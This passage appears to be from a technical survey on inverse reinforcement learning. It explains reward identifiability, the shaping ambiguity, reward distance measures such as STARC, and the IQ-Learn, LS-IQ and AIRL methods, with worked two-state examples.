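Shaping leaves the policy unchanged but changes the Q-function, so a critic whose Q-values are correct in absolute level rules out every shaped alternative. Suppose one DQN agent learns the two-state task from the true reward and another learns it from the advantage reward, (−0.9, 0, 0, −0.9). If both critics are exact, the first agent's Q-values are 8.1, 9, 10 and 9.1. The second agent's are −0.9, 0, 0 and −0.9, the same as its rewards, because the optimal value of both states is zero under the advantage reward. The agents act identically, but inverting each critic gives the reward that agent was trained on.

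Action choices don't determine this level, so the fitting procedure has to supply a value v(s) for each state. If that value is off by Φ(s), the recovered reward is a shaped version of the true one. A fitted Q-function can therefore predict every action probability perfectly and still give a reward of 6 for leaving s2. More demonstrations of the same agent in the same environment don't help, because the error doesn't change the behaviour that the Q-function predicts.

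A critic is more informative about the reward than a policy only if the overall level of its Q-values in each state is accurate. If training leaves all the Q-values in a state too high by the same amount, the agent still behaves correctly, but inversion returns a shaped reward. A network that estimates only advantages lacks this level, so it is no more informative about the reward than a soft policy.

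If designers trained an agent on a shaped reward to speed up learning, inverting even an exact critic returns that shaped reward and can't separate the task from the hints they added. The result correctly identifies what the training rewarded, but that may not be what the designers cared about.

### Agents that always take the best action

A soft agent's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. A hard-optimal agent has no entropy bonus and takes only the best actions, so its behaviour shows just which actions are best and is consistent with many more rewards.

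*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes them all. A reward r₂ has the same optimal actions as r₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

r₂(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under r₁. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of r₂. To build such a reward, choose any Ψ, give each optimal action the reward Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and give every other action any lower reward. With Ψ = 0, for example, (−5, 0, 0, −0.01) explains the behaviour in the two-state world as well as the true reward does.

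Both kinds of policy leave the value of each state undetermined. Once those values are chosen, the soft policy fixes every reward, whereas the hard-optimal policy only sets an upper bound on the rewards of suboptimal actions. In the two-state world, the soft policy restricts the four unknown rewards to a plane, but the hard-optimal policy restricts them only to a four-dimensional region. Any small enough change to the reward therefore leaves the hard-optimal policy unchanged.

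If each state has one optimal action, giving those actions equal positive rewards and all other actions zero keeps them optimal. Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive rewards will do, but unequal ones do not always work. In the two-state world, a reward of 10 for going and 1 for staying in s2 makes shuttling between the states the best plan, because the agent can earn the 10 repeatedly.

The extra freedom matters when an analyst wants to rank suboptimal policies. The reward (0, 0, 1, −1), which differs from the true reward only in penalising "back", has the same optimal policy but reverses the order of two others. Starting from s1, shuttling between the states is worth 4.7 under the true reward and −4.7 under this one, while staying in s1 forever is worth 0 under both. A soft agent's behaviour would reveal the difference, because it would leave s2 with probability 0.29 under the true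 reward and 0.07 under this one.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and redistribution across next states. A soft-optimal policy therefore determines the complete ranking, so any reward that fits it is as useful as the true one for planning in the same environment. This guarantee doesn't extend to other dynamics or discounts, as a later section discusses. A hard-optimal policy determines the ranking only in trivial environments, such as one with a single state and two actions. If the agent always chooses the same one of several equally good actions, its behaviour doesn't even determine the full set of optimal policies.

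Assuming the wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies. A soft agent with temperature τ and reward r acts like one with temperature 1 and reward r/τ, so an analyst who wrongly assumes a temperature of 1 recovers r/τ, up to shaping. Skalse and Abate show that, with the dynamics and discount fixed, a wrong temperature is the only error in the soft model that always preserves the ranking.

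### Which data leave which ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the analysis to other kinds of data. For each kind, the paper groups the reward functions that would produce the same data, however much is collected. It also groups the rewards that are interchangeable for a given use, such as computing an optimal policy. The data are good enough for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data are also interchangeable for it. The table gives the main results for rewards of the form r(s,a), assuming the analyst knows the dynamics and the discount.

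| What the analyst has | What remains free |
|---|---|
| A Q-function (fixed-policy, optimal or soft) | Nothing |
| An advantage function | Shaping |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping |
| Recorded runs of a soft-optimal agent | Shaping, and rewards in states the agent cannot reach |
| All optimal actions in every state | The value of each state, and how bad the suboptimal actions are |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state, and rewards in unreachable states |
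| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Nothing |

The last row concerns people who compare two short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one, a common source of data for training reward models. Shaping changes the total reward of a stretch by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so it changes the comparison between stretches with different starting points or endings. These comparisons therefore remove the ambiguity, but only under two strong assumptions. First, people must judge each stretch by the reward inside it and ignore any reward likely to follow its final state. Second, the rate at which they make mistakes must depend on the difference in reward in exactly the assumed way. If they made no mistakes, their answers would show only which stretch was better, not by how much, and the reward would be ambiguous again.

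The row for a soft-optimal policy also holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, another common model of human demonstrators. They choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βA(s,a)), where A is the ordinary optimal advantage and β is a constant. They earn no entropy bonus, so their values differ from a soft agent's. But the advantage can still be recovered from their action probabilities, so exactly the shaping ambiguity remains.

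### States and actions that never occur

Recorded runs constrain the reward less than the policy itself does because they contain nothing about states the agent never visits. In a finite world, these are the states it cannot reach from its starting points. But a robot's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously, so any exact combination has probability zero, and "never visited" needs a more careful definition.

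Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theory to these general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by shaping plus a change confined to state-action pairs the agent visits with probability zero. In such tasks, the potential may change between time steps but must be zero after the last one. If the two rewards must also produce the same action probabilities in states the agent never enters, they can differ only by shaping.

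A soft agent takes every available action with nonzero probability, so which state-action pairs go unvisited depends on the dynamics and the starting distribution, not on the reward. If a robot always starts in a room with a locked door, data from that room doesn't constrain the reward beyond the door. An IRL method will still output rewards for those states, but they come from the method's defaults.

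Assumptions about the form of the reward can reduce the ambiguity. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, apart from changes on unvisited pairs, the weights are then ambiguous only in directions that produce a shaping term. Suppose the analyst of the two-state world knows that the reward has the form (0, 0, w, w). No nonzero w makes this a shaping term, so only w = 1 is consistent with the soft agent's behaviour. A reward that depends only on the state, or an anchor action whose reward is known in advance, can also reduce the ambiguity under conditions given in later sections.

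### Comparing rewards despite shaping

Shaping makes it hard to judge how close a recovered reward is to the true one. The advantage reward (−0.9, 0, 0, −0.9) is equivalent to the true reward, yet the Euclidean distance between them is 2.33. The reward (1, 1, 0, 0), which reverses the task by rewarding s1 over s2, is closer to the true reward, at a distance of 2.

Better measures first replace each reward with a standard representative of all its shaped versions, a step called canonicalisation. EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) does this by averaging over states and actions from a chosen distribution, without using the dynamics. DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states in those averages from the dynamics. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, criticise both and propose a family of alternatives.

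One version of STARC works in three steps:

1. Choose any policy, compute its value function under the reward, and replace the reward with r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), the advantage under that policy. All shaped versions of a reward have the same advantage, so this removes shaping.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that a reward and its double count as the same. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays as it is.
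3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

The table applies these steps to the two-state world with the coin-toss policy.

| Reward | Advantage under the coin toss | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1), the true reward | (−0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45) | 0 |
| (−0.9, 0, 0, −0.9) | (−0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.38 |
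| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.45, −0.45, −0.45, 0.45) | 1 |

The advantage reward is now at distance 0 and the reversed task is at the maximum distance. The reward that penalises "back" lies in between because it has the same best policy as the true reward but ranks the other policies differently.

EPIC wrongly separates the two rewards in this example. In the form that Skalse and colleagues analyse, with uniform sampling, it puts the true reward and the advantage reward 0.71 apart on the same scale from 0 to 1. The canonicalised rewards agree on every possible transition, but EPIC also samples impossible ones, such as choosing to stay in s1 but arriving in s2, where the two rewards have opposite signs. This happens when the recovered reward has the form r(s,a), with the expectation over next states already taken. If the analyst keeps γΦ(s′) as a separate term for each possible next state, EPIC gives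 a distance of 0. DARD uses the dynamics, but like EPIC it removes only differences due to shaping, not those due to redistributing reward across next states, so it can also separate rewards that rank all policies identically.

STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using a recovered reward. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another because the recovered reward favours the change. Its loss under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Conversely, a large distance means that some such switch would cause a large loss. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound for EPIC that covers only optimal policies, and Wulfe and colleagues proved none for DARD. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, STARC distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than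 EPIC and DARD did. However, the constants depend on the environment, and the theorems show only that they exist, so a distance of 0.1 can correspond to different losses in different tasks.

The measure requires the dynamics, the discount and a good estimate of one policy's value function. A distance of 0 in one environment does not guarantee a distance of 0 in another. Because the measure compares two rewards, researchers can use it to test a method on tasks where they know the true reward, or to check whether two methods agree, but not to grade a single recovered reward when the true reward is unknown.

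Canonicalising also discards the information that makes an exact critic more useful than behaviour. A method that inverts the critic and recovers (0, 0, 1, 1) gets the same perfect score as one that returns the advantage. An analyst who wants to know what the agent's training rewarded should compare the rewards entry by entry instead.

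## Inverse soft-Q learning

Garg and colleagues designed IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) in 2021, mainly for imitation. It fits one soft Q-function to expert data and derives both the policy and the reward from that function. Demonstrations don't determine the value of each state, so any method that fits a Q-function to them must choose those values in some other way. IQ-Learn does so by penalizing large rewards.

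### From rewards and policies to one Q-function

IQ-Learn starts from a standard form of maximum-entropy IRL. Let ρ_π(s,a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let ρ_E be the same quantity for the expert. If the soft agent of the two-state example always starts in s1, its shares are 0.10 for staying in s1, 0.26 for going, 0.45 for staying in s2 and 0.18 for going back. The method looks for the reward that maximises, and the policy that minimises,

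L(π,r) = E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first two terms are the average reward over the expert's visits and over the learner's. H(π) is the learner's average entropy, and ψ is a convex regulariser that penalises the reward. Maximising over r gives high rewards to what the expert does more often than the learner. Minimising over π maximises the learner's reward plus entropy, which is the usual problem for a soft agent. Without ψ, an arbitrarily large reward could multiply any mismatch between the learner and the expert.

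The obvious procedure is a nested loop that trains a new policy after each adjustment to the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) saves time by alternating small updates to a reward model and a policy, but this kind of training is often unstable.

Garg and colleagues avoid the alternation by changing variables. For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, as an earlier section showed, so they replace r(s,a) with Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)] and search over Q instead. Here V^π(s) is the policy's average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s). The learner's reward and entropy then combine into a single term, because their discounted total is the soft value of the starting state s₀:

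E_π[r(s,a)] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)]

The factor 1 − γ appears because the visit shares add up to 1.

After this substitution, the policy affects L only through V^π, which is lower than log Σ exp Q(s,a) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the softmax of Q. Raising V^π in any state lowers L, provided that a higher reward on expert data never lowers the objective once the penalty is included. The policy that minimizes L is therefore the softmax of Q, which makes the divergence zero in every state. This formula solves the inner problem, which would otherwise need a full run of reinforcement learning.

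To keep the remaining problem simple, Garg and colleagues compute the penalty only over the expert's visits, as the average of r − φ(r) for some concave function φ. Their final objective is to choose Q to maximise

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). The expression inside φ is the inverse Bellman operator, so the first term favours Q-functions that imply high rewards for the expert's actions, with diminishing returns as those rewards grow. The second term lowers the soft value of the starting states, which is the most that any policy could earn there in reward and entropy. Together they favour a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best alternative.

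The objective is concave in Q, so if Q is a table with one entry per state and action, gradient ascent reaches the single best solution. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network because its outputs are not linear in its weights.

### Training and reading out the reward

For discrete actions, IQ-Learn is a small modification of soft Q-learning:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the expert data and another from the learner's own experience.
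2. Compute V(s) and V(s′) with the log-sum-exp, and the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each expert transition.
3. Take a gradient step that raises the average of φ over the expert rewards and lowers the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over both batches.
4. Act with the softmax of Q, store the new transitions and repeat.

The third step replaces the starting-state term, (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over a policy's visits. The two are equal for any policy because the intermediate values cancel, as they do for shaping. Garg and colleagues found that training on starting states alone overfitted the values of those states, and that half expert and half learner data worked best. Their offline version cannot interact with the environment, so it uses expert transitions for both terms.

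The version for continuous actions adds an actor, as Soft Actor-Critic does, and alternates between improving Q for the current actor and moving the actor towards the softmax of Q. The change adds about 15 lines of code to a standard implementation.

After training, the recovered reward for a transition is r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Suppose Q(s,a) = 3, the next state's two Q-values are 2 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Then V(s′) = log(e² + e¹) = 2.313 and r = 3 − 0.9 × 2.313 = 0.918. If training had left both of the next state's Q-values 1 higher, the agent would act identically in that state, but the recovered reward would be 0.018. The regulariser determines the level of these Q-values.

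### What the regulariser selects

Kang shows that the objective determines little without the penalty. In that case φ(x) = x, and the two terms reduce to the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the average log-probability that the softmax policy gives to the expert's actions, which is also the objective of behavioural cloning, the supervised copying of actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this objective unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the deterministic, undiscounted form of the same objective, which connects IQ-Learn to the supervised fine-tuning of language models, the subject of a later section.

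The usual penalty is r²/4α averaged over expert visits, so φ(x) = x − x²/4α, where a larger α means a weaker penalty. With this choice, the policy that solves the problem keeps the Pearson χ² divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E small. The optimal reward follows from a short calculation. For a fixed policy, each state-action pair contributes

ρ_E(r − r²/4α) − ρ_π r

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives ρ_E(1 − r/2α) = ρ_π, and therefore

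r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a))

This agrees with the appendix to the IQ-Learn paper, which lists 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E) for α = 1. The main text also writes the penalty as αr², which changes the factor 2α to 1/(2α). The reward is positive where the expert visits more often than the learner, negative where the learner visits more often, and zero where they visit equally often.

At the solution, the recovered reward measures the remaining mismatch between learner and expert. Some mismatch must remain unless the expert acts uniformly at random, because an exact match would make every reward zero, and a soft agent with zero reward acts uniformly at random. Weakening the penalty shrinks the mismatch, but 2α grows to compensate, so the rewards approach finite values.

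These limiting values can be computed exactly for the two-state example. A very weak penalty selects the shaped version of the true reward with the smallest average squared value over the expert's visits. The table assumes unlimited demonstrations from the soft agent.

| Reward | s1, stay | s1, go | s2, stay | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IQ-Learn, expert starts in s1 | −0.64 | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
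| IQ-Learn, expert starts in s2 | −0.69 | −0.20 | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The two actions in s2 have the same true reward, but IQ-Learn gives them rewards with opposite signs. At α = 100, a recovered reward of 0.30 for staying in s2 means that the learner spends about 0.15% less time on that action than the expert does.

The recovered reward also changes with the expert's starting state, even when the agent, its policy, the environment and the true reward stay the same. The starting state affects how often the expert visits each state, and therefore which rewards the penalty weights most.

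The zero point of the recovered reward carries no information either. Multiplying the optimal reward by ρ_E and summing gives 2α(1 − 1) = 0, so the expert's average recovered reward is zero whenever the expert takes every action that the learner does. The average true reward of the soft agent that starts in s1 is 0.64.

The reward depends on the regulariser. The IQ-Learn appendix lists several, and each gives a reward that is a function of the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the ratio itself, which is never negative. Total variation gives only ½ or −½, depending on whether the expert or the policy visits the state-action pair more often.

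Calling the output "the" reward is therefore misleading. Kang describes selecting a reward through the regulariser as "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification of the ground-truth reward". The data do not favour the small rewards that IQ-Learn returns over the larger ones the designers may have used. When the penalty is weak, this matters little for planning in the same environment, because shaped versions of a reward rank all policies in the same order. A strong penalty causes more problems because it also pulls the policy towards random behaviour, and the recovered reward may then not be a shaped version of the true one.

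Random transitions introduce another distortion. The penalty squares the implied reward, which training usually computes from a single sampled next state. Kang shows that squaring this single-sample estimate adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the intended square. In IQ-Learn's penalty, the extra term favours Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values, even if their true values differ. The problem does not arise in deterministic environments.

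### How well the rewards matched the true ones

Garg and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on tasks where they knew the true ones. Their best-known result is on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Using 10 expert demonstrations, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between each episode's total recovered reward and its total true reward. In the same comparison, GAIL reached 0.90, and SQIL, an imitation method that assigns a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the learner's, reached 0.72.

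The paper's other correlations vary more:

| Task | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 0.92 |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

A correlation between episode totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the effect of shaping cancels within an episode. In the two-state world, the IQ-Learn reward for an expert starting in s1 has a step-by-step correlation of only 0.65 with the true reward, when each action is weighted by how often the expert takes it. Yet over long episodes from s1, the discounted totals of the two rewards differ only by a constant, so their correlation is 1. Differences in episode length can also raise the correlation. In CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so the test shows only that recovered totals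 grow with episode length.

The Hopper result shows that IQ-Learn's reward can separate good episodes from bad ones, which is enough to rank policies on that task. It doesn't show that the recovered reward for any single transition is close to the true reward. Garg and colleagues also don't report which policies produced the Hopper episodes, which matters because a high correlation is easier to get from a mixture of early falls and long runs than from episodes of similar quality.

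Garg and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn in two grid worlds. In one, an agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or stay put, and the paper plots the rewards that IQ-Learn recovered from 30 demonstrations. In the other, they compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy IRL, which recomputes soft values for each candidate reward. The two methods recovered very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast. This is good evidence that IQ-Learn's shortcut works, but it cannot show that either method found the designers' reward, since both used the same ambiguous data.

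Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in other environments. Changing the dynamics changes how often the expert and the learner visit each state, which changes the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E in the reward formula even if the task stays the same. Garg and colleagues also propose a variant for rewards that depend only on the state. It replaces the expert's actions with the learner's in the states the expert visited, and in a small maze it gave high rewards on every side of the goal. The next section covers the conditions under which such rewards transfer to new dynamics.

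### Repairs in LS-IQ

The ratio ρ_π/ρ_E has no upper limit. If the learner often does something that the expert almost never does, the reward for it becomes extremely negative, and so do the Q-values. Garg and colleagues' code for continuous control partly avoided this by applying the penalty to the learner's data as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LS-IQ* that this departs from the derivation, because the penalty now depends on the policy and the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly.

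They then worked out what the modified penalty does. With equal weight on the two sets of data and a constant c for its strength, the optimal reward is

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Suppose the learner spends 10% of its time on an action to which the expert gives 0.1%. The original formula with α = 1 gives 2(1 − 100) = −198, while the new one with c = 1 gives −0.98.

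Al-Hafez and colleagues also showed that, apart from the entropy term, this objective amounts to a least-squares problem that pulls the implied reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] towards 1/c on expert data and towards −1/c on the learner's. They built the algorithm LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) on this result. It closely resembles SQIL, except that the two target rewards are symmetric around zero. The recovered reward measures how expert-like an action is compared with the learner's current behaviour.

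Fixed target rewards limit the possible Q-values. In one experiment c was 0.5, so rewards lay between −2 and 2. Q-values were limited to between −200 and 200, which implies γ = 0.99. LS-IQ clips its training targets to this Q-value range, which stops the runaway Q-values that Al-Hafez and colleagues saw without clipping.

For expert actions, LS-IQ also replaces the usual training target with the highest possible Q-value, here 200. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this only intuitively and acknowledge that it biases the objective towards expert data, but it considerably improved imitation performance. If the network fits this target along a whole demonstration and the next state's value is also 200, the recovered reward at every step is 200 − 0.99 × 200 = 2. Because all of the expert's steps then have the same reward, it doesn't show which of them the expert was working towards.

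LS-IQ also corrects how IQ-Learn treats absorbing states, which an agent cannot leave. The usual example is the state a robot enters when it falls over and the episode ends. IQ-Learn sets the value of such a state to zero, and the effect depends on the rewards elsewhere. If they are mostly negative, ending the episode early is attractive, and if they are mostly positive, surviving is attractive regardless of what the expert did.

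LS-IQ instead treats the absorbing state as one in which the agent stays forever, collecting the same target reward at each step. Its value can then be computed directly, without any learning, as

V(absorbing) = r_A/(1 − γ)

where r_A is 1/c for expert data and −1/c for the learner's. In the example above, a learner that falls over gets a Q-value target of −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200. Under IQ-Learn's convention the target would be only −2, as if falling were no worse than one bad step.

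An analyst recovering rewards has to value absorbing states the same way the critic's training did. For the fall, subtracting the discounted value of the absorbing state gives −200 + 198 = −2, the target reward in training. Subtracting zero instead gives −200, which looks like an enormous penalty for falling.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on a simple task in which a point has to reach a goal without entering a zone that ends the episode. The agent reached the goal consistently with the correction, but not with IQ-Learn's convention. When they clipped the Q-values but left out the correction on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, some training runs failed. In these runs, the average Q-value of ordinary actions was close to or below that of actions that ended the episode.

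They also added separate critics for the entropy bonus and the policy-dependent part of the penalty. These critics restore the correct policy update but had little effect on performance. Overall, LS-IQ matched or beat IQ-Learn, SQIL, GAIL and a GAIL variant across five simulated locomotion tasks, with between 1 and 25 demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. LS-IQ filled in the missing actions with a model trained on the learner's transitions, and did about as well as it did with the real actions.

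The LS-IQ experiments measure the agents' performance, not how closely the recovered rewards match the true ones. They are evidence for more stable imitation. Bounded rewards are also easier to work with, but the bound comes from the choice of c, so it doesn't indicate how large the true reward is.

### Benchmark scores and later use

IQ-Learn's scores were state of the art in 2021. With one demonstration on Humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for ValueDICE (another method that learns a Q-function from demonstrations), and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations on Atari games, it came close to the expert on Pong (19 against 21) and Space Invaders (807 against 823), but fell well short on BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295).

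The paper also shows why using the dynamics helps. In a small test environment, the single demonstration never entered a state that an imitator could reach by chance. Behavioural cloning had no data on what to do there and earned 54 points out of 100. The online version of IQ-Learn could try the state out, so it learned to return to the expert's path and earned all 100. The offline version cannot try states out. When Garg and colleagues moved LunarLander's starting position to a corner of the screen, the offline version tended to fly out of the frame, whereas the online version recovered and landed.

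In 2025 and 2026, researchers were using IQ-Learn mainly as a baseline or a starting point. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) compares a new way of assigning rewards to offline data with IQ-Learn and other methods. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) chooses IQ-Learn as a representative method for learning a reward from expert trajectories.

In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that IQ-Learn and LS-IQ still struggle when a drone must choose continuous actions from camera images, partly because goal and collision states are hard to handle at speed. Their planner keeps the inverse soft-Q framework but treats absorbing states differently and adds a second training objective to help it interpret images. Although trained entirely in simulation, it flew real drones through forests and around structures at an average of 7 metres per second.

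*DO-IQS* (Kuchko, 2025) adapts IQ-Learn to problems where the only decision is when to stop, such as when to shut down a machine before it fails. Each demonstration contains only one stopping decision, so the method has few examples to learn from, and existing methods often fail on these decisions. Kuchko adds extra copies of the rare cases and a learned model of the dynamics. She also evaluates whether the method recovers the set of states in which the expert would stop. Unlike the reward, that set is unique, so the result can be compared with a single correct answer.

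Part of LS-IQ's design now has theoretical support. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a related algorithm that penalises squared rewards over both expert and learner data and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, where N is the number of demonstrations and K is the number of practice episodes. In earlier guarantees for comparably general settings, the error shrinks only with the square roots of N and K, so halving it takes four times the data instead of twice. The error is the gap in the regularised imitation objective, so the theorem explains why the penalty speeds up imitation, but the recovered reward still depends on the penalty as much as before.

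## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and disentangled rewards

IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment where it learned them. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to learn rewards that carry over to new dynamics. Like GAIL, it trains a learner and a classifier against each other. The classifier estimates whether each transition (s, a, s′) came from the expert or the learner, and the learner changes its behaviour to make its transitions harder to tell from the expert's. Unlike GAIL's classifier, AIRL's contains separate reward and value functions.

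### A classifier that contains the Bellman equation

GAIL's classifier is an unrestricted network. Once the learner matches the expert, the best output is 0.5 for every transition, and a constant output contains no information about the reward. AIRL avoids this by putting the learner's own action probability into the classifier:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

Here D is the estimated probability that the transition came from the expert, π is the learner's current policy, and f is a score that the classifier learns. Suppose exp f is 0.71 for "go" in s1 of the two-state example. If the learner chooses "go" with probability 0.5, D is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.5) = 0.59, so the transition looks slightly more likely to have come from the expert. If the learner chooses "go" with probability 0.71, D falls to 0.5, but f stays the same and still holds the information about the expert.

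Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and store its transitions.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D rises on the expert's transitions and falls on the learner's.
3. Give the learner the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the learner is a soft agent with reward f. At the ideal end point of training, the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp f must equal the expert's action probability. Then f = log π(a|s), which is the advantage of a soft-optimal expert.

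As Kang points out, this advantage is no more than an analyst could learn by estimating the expert's action probabilities directly. AIRL's contribution is to split the score into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. So g can represent the reward and h the value function. Solving for g gives g(s) = [f + h(s)] − γh(s′). When h equals V, the bracketed term is the advantage plus the value, which is Q(s,a), and the formula is the inverse Bellman operator. AIRL therefore inverts the Bellman equation inside the classifier, where it also learns the value function instead of taking it from a critic.

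In the two-state example, the soft expert's advantages are −1.24, −0.34, −0.34 and −1.24. Each is 0.34 below the ordinary optimal advantage, and a constant difference only shifts g, so we can use the rounder numbers:

- s1, stay: g(s1) + 0.9h(s1) − h(s1) = −0.9
- s1, go: g(s1) + 0.9h(s2) − h(s1) = 0
- s2, stay: g(s2) + 0.9h(s2) − h(s2) = 0
- s2, back: g(s2) + 0.9h(s1) − h(s2) = −0.9

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(s2) − h(s1) = 1. The first and third then give g(s1) = 0.1h(s1) − 0.9 and g(s2) = 0.1h(s2), so g(s2) − g(s1) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Both differences are right, since the optimal values are 9 and 10 and the true rewards are 0 and 1.

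Only one constant remains free. Kang shows that adding c to h in every state adds (1 − γ)c to g. For example, if h(s1) is 0, g is −0.9 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. This constant matters only in tasks where the agent can end an episode.

### What disentangling achieves

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. A shaped reward is not always disentangled.

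After the change described in the first section, "stay" in s1 leads to s2 and "go" leaves the agent in s1. The table gives the discounted total reward of two plans that start in s1.

| Reward | Remain in s1 | Move to s2 and remain there |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 9 |
| Advantage of each action in the old world | 0 | −0.9 |
| AIRL's g (−0.9 in s1, 0.1 in s2) | −9 | 0 |

An agent that receives the old advantages as its reward chooses "go" forever and never reaches s2, because "go" was the right action in the old environment. The two plans differ by 9 under AIRL's g, as they do under the true reward.

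Fu and colleagues give a similar example with three states and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The original reward is 1 for visiting A and −1 for visiting B. A shaped reward can instead give 1 for taking action a in S and −1 for taking action b. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing a and gets −1 under the original reward on every round trip.

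Two theorems in the paper connect disentangled rewards to state-only rewards, which depend only on the state. Both assume that the true reward is state-only. By Theorem 5.1, if the dynamics also satisfy a "decomposability condition" and a method recovers a state-only reward that produces the right optimal policy, that reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Theorem 5.2 is a converse, in which a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only.

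Theorem 5.2 is simple to explain for rewards of the form r(s,a). Under some dynamics, every action in a state leads to the same next state. Under the true reward, the agent is then indifferent between those actions, so a disentangled reward must be the same for each of them.

Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, but that version is too strong. By the shaping theorem, r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has the same optimal policy as r(s) under any dynamics, provided s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. AIRL's score f has this form. In the swapped world, f is 0 for moving from s1 to s2 and −0.9 for staying in s1, whichever action has that effect, so the agent still goes to s2. The advantage fails to transfer only when the analyst has assigned it to the action's label instead of the transition.

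The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The two-state world satisfies the condition because the agent can reach both states from s1 in one step. More generally, the condition holds if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

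The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses these links to rule out shaping. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. If neither reward depends on the action, E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action. In a deterministic world, all states that can follow s therefore have the same potential. The links extend this equality to every state, so Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

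Kang identifies four premises behind AIRL's result: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are linked and the data cover them, and training reaches the exact optimum. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity can return or another kind of error can appear.

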